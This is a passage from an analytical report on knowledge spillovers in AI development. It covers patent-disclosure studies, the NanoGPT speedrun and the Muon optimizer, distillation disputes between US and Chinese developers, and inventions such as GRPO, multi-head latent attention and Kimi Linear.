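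The two studies may differ because they measured exposure differently. Hegde and colleagues measured the combined effect of having to reveal work sooner and seeing rivals' work sooner, since companies in a slow field experience both. Valentine compared companies that had to reveal more with companies that did not. Some companies that did not have to reveal more may have benefited from reading their rivals' applications, which would make those rivals look worse by comparison.

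Suppose two rivals each spend 100 on research. One has kept its patent applications secret for three years, and the other already publishes after 18 months. After the Act, the first cuts its spending to 94 because its secrets come out sooner, and the second raises its spending to 110 because it can build on what the first discloses. Comparing the two companies suggests that the Act reduced research by 16, although their total spending has risen from 200 to 204.

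*The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures* (Kim and Valentine, 2021) supports this explanation. It found that innovation increased at firms whose rivals had to reveal more and decreased at firms that had to reveal more themselves. Disclosure therefore both weakened incentives and helped firms learn from others, but to some extent these effects occurred at different companies.

The studies also measured delay differently, which could matter. Hegde and colleagues used average delays for each field because a company's own delays might reflect its size or how much it spends on lawyers. Valentine used companies' own delays, but got similar results after matching similar companies and after using European companies as the comparison. The collapse of the technology boom affects the spending data in both studies, though Valentine still found a decrease after leaving out high-technology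 firms. The evidence that disclosure discouraged some companies is fairly strong, but it is less clear whether total research rose.

The losses Valentine found were concentrated in smaller companies, which cut their research and lost market share. The largest quarter of companies did not change their research intensity and gained market share. The laureates had warned of this. It also shows that easier copying does not always favour the company that is behind. A large firm may have the staff and money to develop a small firm's published idea first, and so gain more from the disclosure than the small firm does.

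Some companies evidently expected to be worse off. Lück and colleagues noted that Nintendo filed just 33 applications in the months around the rule's start, 29 of them on the day before it took effect. Disclosure rules may also affect who invests in a company. IESE Insight, a business school publication, describes a study by David Wehrheim and two co-authors, which found that companies most affected by mandatory patent disclosure attracted more short-term investors before their information became public. This could make long research projects harder to sustain, although a change in investors does not show that research changed.

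But publication can also help an inventor find customers. Hegde and Luo (2018) found that inventors became about 30 percentage points more likely to license a patent before the office granted it. Licence income gives the inventor some return from the spillover, which was much harder to get for a contestant whose code others had copied.

### Why contestants converged and inventors avoided near copies

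In the contest, openness concentrated effort on a few successful approaches. Under the Act, earlier publication seems to have reduced the overlap between almost identical inventions, but similarity between moderately related patents went up. So in both cases, people moved towards the work they could now see. Inventors stopped short of repeating it, while contestants could take a rival's program and improve it slightly.

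Exclusive rights are the most likely reason. An inventor who reads a published application and makes the same thing cannot patent it and may owe royalties, but one who makes something a little different can own the result. Reading the application therefore helps inventors both borrow ideas and avoid duplicating the invention. In the open group, a copied program with a small improvement could win first prize, so contestants had no reason to avoid building something similar to the leader's program. When AI developers can use each other's methods without a licence, they are closer to the contestants in this respect, and earlier disclosure may not reduce near-identical work in the same way.

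The prizes could also explain why contestants concentrated on a few approaches. Everyone in a group was solving the same problem for the same score, and only the top few earned anything. Once people could copy a program that scored 90, an unusual one that scored 60 would earn nothing, even if its approach had more room to improve. A patented invention can make money without being the best of its kind, for example because it is cheaper or suits a particular use. Markets that reward several kinds of product should therefore give followers more reason to differ than a single ranking does. But a variety of markets would not by itself make earlier publication reduce overlap between the closest patents.

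Timing is harder to assess. The open group saw unfinished work immediately, before most people had developed ideas. Patent applications became public 18 months after filing, by which time rivals had often chosen a direction. The mixed group tried 25 approaches, nearly as many as the closed group, which suggests that even a week of secrecy preserved much of the variety. But many of those approaches probably date from the secret week, so the total doesn't show how quickly people converged once they could see each other's code. Timing alone can't easily explain the patent results either. The Act made disclosure earlier, so if earlier disclosure always led people to do the same thing, near-identical patents should have become more common.

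Another contest could separate these explanations. One open group could keep the original rules, while participants in a second would need permission to reuse an approach from the person who first submitted it. A third could award some of the prize money to good programs that differed from the leader's, and a fourth could delay publication by a few days. If only the second group avoided near copies, how AI developers license their methods would matter more for exploration than how soon they disclose them.

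## The NanoGPT speedrun: copying first, inventing later

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they can all read and reuse each other's code. It has run since May 2024, far longer than the two-week TopCoder contest. Its public history shows what people did once they had copied most of what they could.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is a contest to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 3.8% each time. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants can change almost anything except the training and test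 data. Loss varies by chance between runs, so they must run their program enough times to show that its average loss meets the target. The starting point was a program by Andrej Karpathy and others that took 45 minutes. Whoever beats the record publishes the code, and the next contestant can start from there.

### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, analysed the first 77 records. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help sort the records by where the main idea came from:

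- An imported idea is an existing technique or tool that a contestant applied directly. Record 12 switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool, and cut the time by 30%.
- An adapted idea is an existing one that a contestant changed substantially. Record 11 took a pattern of connections between layers from image-processing networks and applied it to a language model.
- An invented idea originated in the speedrun itself, such as Paired Head Attention, a new way for a model to relate the words in a text to each other.

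Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply, because each record speeds up a program that earlier records had already made faster. Their product is about 32, which differs from the total speedup of 31 only because of rounding.

Nearly all the inventions came late:

| | First 20 records | Next 57 records |
|---|---|---|
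| Period | May 2024 to January 2025 | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Training time | 45 to 2.99 minutes | 2.99 to 1.43 minutes |
| Total speed-up | 15-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Invented records | 1 (5%) | About 19 (33%) |
| Speed-up from inventions | 1.26-fold | About 1.27-fold |

The only early invention was Muon, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a speedup of 1.26 times. All the inventions together gave a speedup of 1.6 times, so the later ones contributed about 1.27 times, about as much as Muon alone. Progress was also much slower in the period when invention was common. A rising share of inventions is therefore not a sign that the frontier is moving faster.

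The line between adapting and inventing is partly a matter of judgement. METR counts Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, as an invention. But it combines a technique from 2017 with ideas from Engram, a design by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so someone else might have called it an adaptation.

### How Muon reached large developers

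Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that decides how to change the model's parameters after each batch of text. For each matrix of parameters, training first calculates a gradient G, which shows which changes would reduce the error. Any matrix can be written as

G = USVᵀ,

where U and V describe a set of directions and S gives the strength of the gradient in each. Muon discards S and uses approximately UVᵀ. If the gradient is ten times as strong in one direction as in another, Muon moves the parameters about equally far in both. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as a Newton–Schulz iteration. Jordan estimates that Muon needs about a third less training data than the usual method and adds less than 2% to the running time.

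Muon itself depended on a spillover. Jordan had worked out many of its details in an earlier speedrun for image recognition, but the idea of using a Newton–Schulz iteration came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Bernstein sent Jordan the draft, and the two set the third record with Muon in October 2024.

Large developers soon adopted Muon. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that the American company Arcee also used it, and that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now includes it.

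This supports one step of the exploration argument, that a small group's discovery can spread to developers that did not fund it. It is weaker evidence of an effect on the frontier, because Moonshot and Zhipu AI were behind the leading American developers.

Muon's timing does not fit the idea that catching up leads to exploration. Muon appeared before contestants had imported most of the techniques that would take them below three minutes. They added two standard improvements to the model's design ten days after Muon's record, and FlexAttention the following month. Muon came from a researcher who was already working on optimizers and received a useful draft at the right time.

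### Why contestants began to invent

The share of inventions would have risen even if people had kept inventing at the same rate, because there was less left to import. But the number of inventions also rose, from one in the first eight months to about 19 in the next 14. The contest's growth from about ten contributors in early 2025 to 36 probably explains part of that increase.

Cost is another likely reason. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated the hours of work behind each record. Imported ideas took about two hours for each 1% of speed-up, and invented ideas took roughly eight times as long. A 1% speed-up cost about $200 in labour before record 19, when most ideas were imported, and about $2,500 after that. Importing was cheaper because other researchers had already done most of the work. The estimates are rough, since a language model judged the hours from the code, and METR then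 adjusted them using two contributors' recollections of six records.

Because copying took so much less effort than inventing, contestants had little reason to invent while there were still good ideas to copy. They invented more once those ideas ran low, rather than because copying had freed up effort for exploration. This matters for AI companies because followers may never run out of ideas to copy if the leader keeps producing new methods.

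After the speedrun ran out of ideas to import, successful inventions took months to appear. The record stayed near three minutes from January until July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. In *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (WR stands for world record), a contributor who came up with most of those improvements argued that reading papers and applying them leads people to ideas that everyone else is already testing. The contributor thought that looking closely at how the model handles particular pieces of text was more likely to suggest something new.

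One contributor METR interviewed, who had set 18 records, took a similar approach, rarely reading papers and deliberately looking for "non-paper, weird ideas". This is the contest's clearest example of someone choosing a neglected branch. The contributor chose it because others had already covered the published ideas, not because copying had freed up time.

The list of records also leaves out failed attempts. Both interviewees said most of their time went into ideas that did not work. One tried about 30 ideas over a Christmas break, and only Paired Head Attention succeeded. Contestants may have tried just as many new ideas in 2024 without success, or dropped promising ones because an imported technique offered a quicker gain. The records therefore can't show whether people put more effort into new ideas after they had caught up.

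Contestants also lose less than a company does when others copy them. Jordan invites record-setters to announce their records and collect "all the clout", and their names stay on the list after others build on their code. The incentive effect is therefore weak, since nobody loses sales when a rival uses their idea. Failure is also cheap, as each of METR's interviewees spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records.

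Finally, the speedrun rewards new ways to improve a shared approach more than work on a different one, so an invention there is not necessarily exploration. Everyone works on the same program, and a new idea counts only if it makes that program faster under the existing rules. In January 2025, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by dividing the text into tokens differently. Jordan found the result interesting but did not count it, because contestants had to keep the original tokens.

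### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Jordan expects some of the speedrun's methods to stop working in larger models. But when he scaled the October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the small model.

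Other projects have also used the speedrun's ideas. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that many recent improvements to nanochat, his project for training small chat models, came from the speedrun. He also put the cost of beating the original GPT-2's test score at about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019 (both quoted in Willison, 2026). Much of that fall came from cheaper hardware and better data rather than from the speedrun.

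These models are still hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2. Muon is the only speedrun invention whose use at Kimi K2's scale is well documented.

### Records since March 2026

The largest improvement came after METR's analysis. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists mostly small improvements that together cut the time from about 86 seconds in March to 67.56. One entry then combined several changes and reached 39.9 seconds. In October, Brunborg reported a time of 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional improvement than all the others since January 2025 combined.

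Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table records which tokens most often follow each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. When the text contains "if you prick us, do we not", for example, the table can supply "bleed" even if the model has never seen the line.

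People modeled language by counting which words follow others long before neural networks replaced that method. Brunborg's result suggests that a neglected approach can yield a bigger gain than dozens of refinements to the main one. But METR's classification does not cover this run, which might count as an adaptation because it combines existing ideas. The gain may also be much smaller for large models, which train for months on far more text and so have less need for a table of what they missed.

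AI agents have also contributed to the speedrun, mostly by refining known methods. METR found that four of the first 77 records credited an agent alongside a person, and all four used imported or adapted ideas. When METR later ran six models on the program from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run, the best two made it about 1.5% and 1% faster. The speedrun's maintainer described most of their changes as "fiddling with knobs". According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive cut a later record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

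In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect directly tested whether agents could do more than recombine other people's work. It used a separate version of the contest, in which contestants can change only the optimizer and a few related settings, and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Two agents made about 10,000 training runs. The better one needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but it relied heavily on methods that people had recently published. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting program.

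In a later Prime Intellect experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models had no internet access, so they could not look up other contestants' methods. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, about 82% of the way to the best human result of 2,600. Its methods and those of the other models resembled ones already in the literature. The agents in both experiments had plenty of computing power for exploration, so a lack of spare resources was probably not what kept them from finding fundamentally new methods.

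## How quickly rival laboratories reproduced reasoning models

Large AI developers usually know less about a rival's advance than contestants in the speedrun did, who could read the code behind every record. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, without publishing how it had trained the model. Google had a reasoning model by December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed in February.

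A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. It might try one way of solving an equation, find that it fails, and try another. Developers train this ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

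OpenAI revealed only the general idea behind o1. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 did better both with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it took. But OpenAI kept the exact method, the data and the size of the model secret. It also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so rivals could not simply collect the full reasoning and train on it.

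DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a simple program scores them. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct, with each correct answer scoring 1 and each wrong one scoring 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training weights each answer by its distance from the average in standard deviations, which is about +1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct answers and less likely to reason as it did in the wrong ones. The paper showed that this could work without first training the model on examples of reasoning. It also described two approaches that had failed, which could help other developers avoid repeating them.

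In early 2024, months before o1 came out, DeepSeek had already published the way of weighting answers that it used to train R1, so R1 was not purely a copy of o1. But o1 showed that this kind of training was worth a large investment.

Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the frontier at its release, which matches the time since OpenAI released the o1 preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek may have needed more or less time than that to reproduce o1's abilities. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true lag longer. But Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement, although it released its first reasoning model five months later. If that is true, much of the delay between rival releases came after the followers had worked out the main idea.

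### What copying saved

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as many. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. Copying accounts for only part of the difference, because DeepSeek also made its own improvements in efficiency.

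Distillation gives a more direct measure, because DeepSeek also used R1 to teach smaller models. It collected about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which consist of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
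|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers would score 25%. Distillation reduced the estimated pre-training compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and at least 100-fold on MATH. A developer that tested only mathematics would therefore greatly overestimate how much compute it had saved.

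There is little evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI distils its own large models into "mini" versions, which probably have several times fewer parameters. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred the larger model's only about 56% of the time. From such cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller without closing it.

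If distillation makes a follower's compute go three times as far, a leader with ten times the compute has an effective advantage of 3.3 times. If effective compute at the frontier triples every year, distillation shortens the leader's lead from about two years to about 13 months. The follower still can't reach the frontier unless it gets more compute or finds better methods of its own.

### What followers still have to pay for

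Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it, which might take three months in Epoch AI's example. The leader keeps improving in the meantime. The follower also has to find out which details matter, which is one reason MiniMax and Zhipu AI still need so many experiments of their own.

Distillation can't replace all of the reinforcement learning either. To work well as an agent, for example when fixing a bug in a large program, a model usually needs practice at the task as well as examples from another model. The follower has to build thousands of practice tasks, run its model on them and check the results. A stronger model can help write the tasks and grade the results, but the follower still pays for the practice.

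A distilled model may also be weaker than its scores suggest. OpenAI's mini models often do worse than the originals at recalling facts, and a developer can choose training examples that suit popular tests. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index at its release in July 2026, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, released seven months earlier, on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Heavy distillation could explain these uneven results, but so could a focus on programming for unrelated reasons.

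Estimates from other industries also suggest that spillovers are valuable but too small to replace a company's own resources. Epoch AI cites a finding that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. Market value is a poor proxy for AI capability, but an effect of that size would not make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

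### The accusations of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

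A follower might want more from a stronger model than its answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer and to grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a new model could begin helping a follower within a day of its release.

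Judging by the number of exchanges, the three companies probably benefited to very different degrees. Epoch AI uses a rough guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. At that rate, MiniMax could have collected at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion tokens, which is enough to teach particular skills but unlikely to explain most of a frontier model's ability.

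Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses and account data, which outsiders cannot check. The company also had an interest in the conclusion, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. Distillation is common, and Anthropic says developers legitimately use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as part of a dispute about the line between theft and standard industry practice. Some have suggested that Anthropic itself trained on text from DeepSeek's models, though Epoch AI, which mentions these suggestions, is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

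In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

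The advisory is weaker evidence about the original R1 than it might seem. It lists American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and its base model, V3. But most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so such data could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

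Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a company representative credited K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture. The representative was not directly answering Anthropic's February accusation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a better architecture gets more performance from each unit of compute and another model's outputs can supply useful training data.

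Around August to October 2025, scores for the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than those of their American rivals, but the timing alone doesn't show why. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* considers large-scale distillation as an explanation, but also notes that followers have a clear target and that some may have trained specifically for the kinds of task in the index.

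### How leaders have made copying harder

Anthropic responded by using software to detect suspicious patterns of use, checking new accounts more strictly, and sharing information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a developer mistook an honest customer for a distiller, that customer would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

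OpenAI has concentrated on protecting its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that got models to reproduce hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption that protected it. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence of this.

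In November, OpenAI described its defences against distillation in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, OpenAI had trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks, and the students that saw a stronger model's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, though a follower can still train on answers and summaries.

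OpenAI also tested how often attackers could extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation. Attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. When a user edits an earlier message, the system now deletes the reasoning that followed it, so the user can't get the model to explain what it had been thinking. The system also now checks the instructions that a model sends to outside software for hidden reasoning.

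These protections also affect ordinary customers. O'Shei argues that people pay for the reasoning and need to see it, since it often contains the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. A leader could go further and keep its best model private, or offer it only to selected customers. That would deny followers the outputs altogether, but the leader would lose the income from wider sales.

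It is too early to tell whether the restrictions have slowed followers down. 佘 treats the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro as evidence that Chinese developers can progress without distillation, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences. But Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on outputs collected earlier, and the model came out about three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the much lower extraction rate. The next generation of Chinese models will be a better test.

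### Why old capabilities get cheaper so quickly

Researchers often estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. This figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied progress from 2012 to 2023 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The results of Mertens and colleagues imply a similar rate. In recent years, however, the compute that followers need to match an existing model seems to have fallen much faster.

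An analysis posted on an online forum combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with Artificial Analysis scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels, it selected the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models shows how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median reduction was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 57-fold.

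A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's old model once the compute required has fallen tenfold. That takes about 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, 10 months if it falls 16-fold, and 7 months if it falls 57-fold. The usual threefold figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the short lags of recent open-weight models, unless their developers had much more than a tenth of the leader's compute. If Epoch AI's estimates for o1 and R1 are right, the requirement fell even faster in R1's case, dropping tenfold in little over four months.

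The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold yearly reduction in training compute at individual score levels. One critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. When the analyst removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. Other problems are that newer models may be better prepared for the tests and that training compute leaves out the extra computing reasoning models do when they answer questions. Overall, the analyst estimated a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

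None of these figures measures how fast the frontier advances. Suppose a leader trains a model with 1,000 units of compute, and a year later a follower matches it with 50, a 20-fold reduction. The leader has also improved its methods, so 1,000 units now achieve what would have taken 3,000 a year earlier. This advances the frontier as much as a threefold increase in compute would have. The follower gained more because it knew the goal was achievable and could learn from the leader's outputs, whereas the leader had no stronger model to learn from. If better distillation doubled the follower's reduction to 40-fold, the frontier would be no further ahead unless the follower then discovered something the leader could use.

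How quickly better methods advance the frontier is also harder to measure. Measuring it directly would require training models with old methods and today's amounts of compute, which would be expensive and have little practical use. Researchers instead train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

### Knowledge that moves with staff

Employees know things that papers and model outputs don't contain, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) measured the value of such knowledge using more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified about 1.2 million AI workers and traced their moves into American public companies.

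One study scored each company by the average share of AI workers at the firms it hired from, weighted by how many of its AI staff came from each firm. If a company hired eight AI workers from a firm where 5% of staff worked on AI and two from a firm where 1% did, its score would be 4.2%. Companies with twice the score tended to have about a third of a percent more in sales for the same materials, capital and labour. The effect was small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce. Relative to their numbers, the benefit was two to three times as large as earlier studies had found for ordinary IT staff.

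The benefit also came mainly from hiring people from firms with few layers of management or a habit of rapid experimentation. Companies gained little or nothing when they hired from other firms. Wang and colleagues suggest that people at flatter or more experimental firms do a wider range of work and so have more to pass on. If this applies to AI developers, a rival would gain more by hiring someone who had worked on several parts of a model than by hiring a specialist in one.

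Successful companies may attract better recruits, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforced non-compete agreements. These differences affect who can move but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The results pointed in the same direction, which supports the claim that AI knowledge moves with people. But the study measures sales at companies of all kinds, most of which use AI rather than develop frontier models, so it doesn't show how much sooner a rival could reproduce something like o1.

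Pay probably limits how much Chinese developers gain from hiring researchers who have worked at American companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers move more easily between American companies, which may help explain how Anthropic could reproduce reasoning models so quickly, if the rumour that it did is true.

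### The gap in late 2026

The lag of open-weight models shrank abruptly when DeepSeek added reasoning. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind the frontier, the widest gap in its record. R1 came out less than four weeks later and was only 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. The two figures use different indexes, and SemiAnalysis rates V3 more highly, as roughly equal to the then seven-month-old GPT-4o. By either estimate of V3, reproducing one important method moved DeepSeek several months closer to the frontier.

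*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1, but yaroslavvb found that it later narrowed further, to between 2 and 3.5 months. The first analysis includes private tests, on which open models do worse, so some of the later narrowing may reflect training aimed at public tests.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. The gap in scores has also grown slightly, from about 7 points to 8. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Followers have therefore roughly kept pace with the frontier on this measure since reasoning models arrived, but they have not continued to close the gap.

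The gap depends heavily on who released a model last. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. As Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By early December, after further releases by the leading developers, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change could come from the index, whose tests differ between versions.

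On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points on a separate index designed to stay constant over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was the best American open-weight model, with 323 points and a lag of 177 days. Amazon runs some of the world's largest data centres, so a general shortage of compute probably doesn't explain why it trails Moonshot, though it may have devoted little of that compute to Ergo.

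## What AI followers did with the effort they saved

By 2026 several followers were only a few months behind the frontier. If the exploration argument is right, they should have spent some of the effort they saved by copying on approaches that no leader was pursuing. The best evidence would be the share of a developer's research that went to such approaches before and after it caught up. If a company with 100 researchers had five people on them while it was far behind and 15 a year after it caught up, that would support the argument, especially if similar companies that stayed behind made no such change.

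AI companies don't usually publish such figures, so the evidence has to come from the inventions they announce. These are mostly successes, and a company may announce an idea long after starting work on it. Leading developers also keep most of their designs secret, so an approach that looks neglected from outside could already be in use at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Four inventions from DeepSeek and Moonshot

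DeepSeek came close to the frontier with R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2 in July 2025, becoming one of the strongest open-weight developers. Both companies published much of their research. Four of their best-known inventions appeared between February 2024 and January 2026, two before these models were released and two after.

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method it calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which weights each answer by how its score compares with the average for a group of answers to the same question. An older method from OpenAI, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an answer will score. The critic is often about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead, so the developer doesn't have to train or store a critic. DeepSeek published the method in February 2024, 11 months before R1. Alibaba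 later used it for Qwen3, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its reasoning model Magistral.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Attention is the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Without MLA, the model avoids repeating calculations by storing two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each of its parallel attention heads. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each list, that is 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA compresses these to 576 numbers, from which each head can recover its key and value. DeepSeek introduced MLA with its V2 model in May 2024, eight months before R1. Moonshot later used it in Kimi K2, and Mistral in Mistral Large 3.

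Kimi Linear, which Moonshot published in October 2025, changes attention more deeply. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, and a text twice as long then takes only twice the work. Moonshot's version updates the memory S at each token with the rule

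Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ,

where k and v are the new token's key and value. The factors in α make old information fade, at a different speed in each part of the memory. The bracket removes some of what the model had stored under a similar key, and the last term writes in the new value. The number β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one.

A fixed-size memory loses detail, so Kimi Linear keeps one layer of ordinary attention (MLA) for every three linear layers. This mix cuts the stored keys and values by about three quarters. Moonshot reported output up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens.

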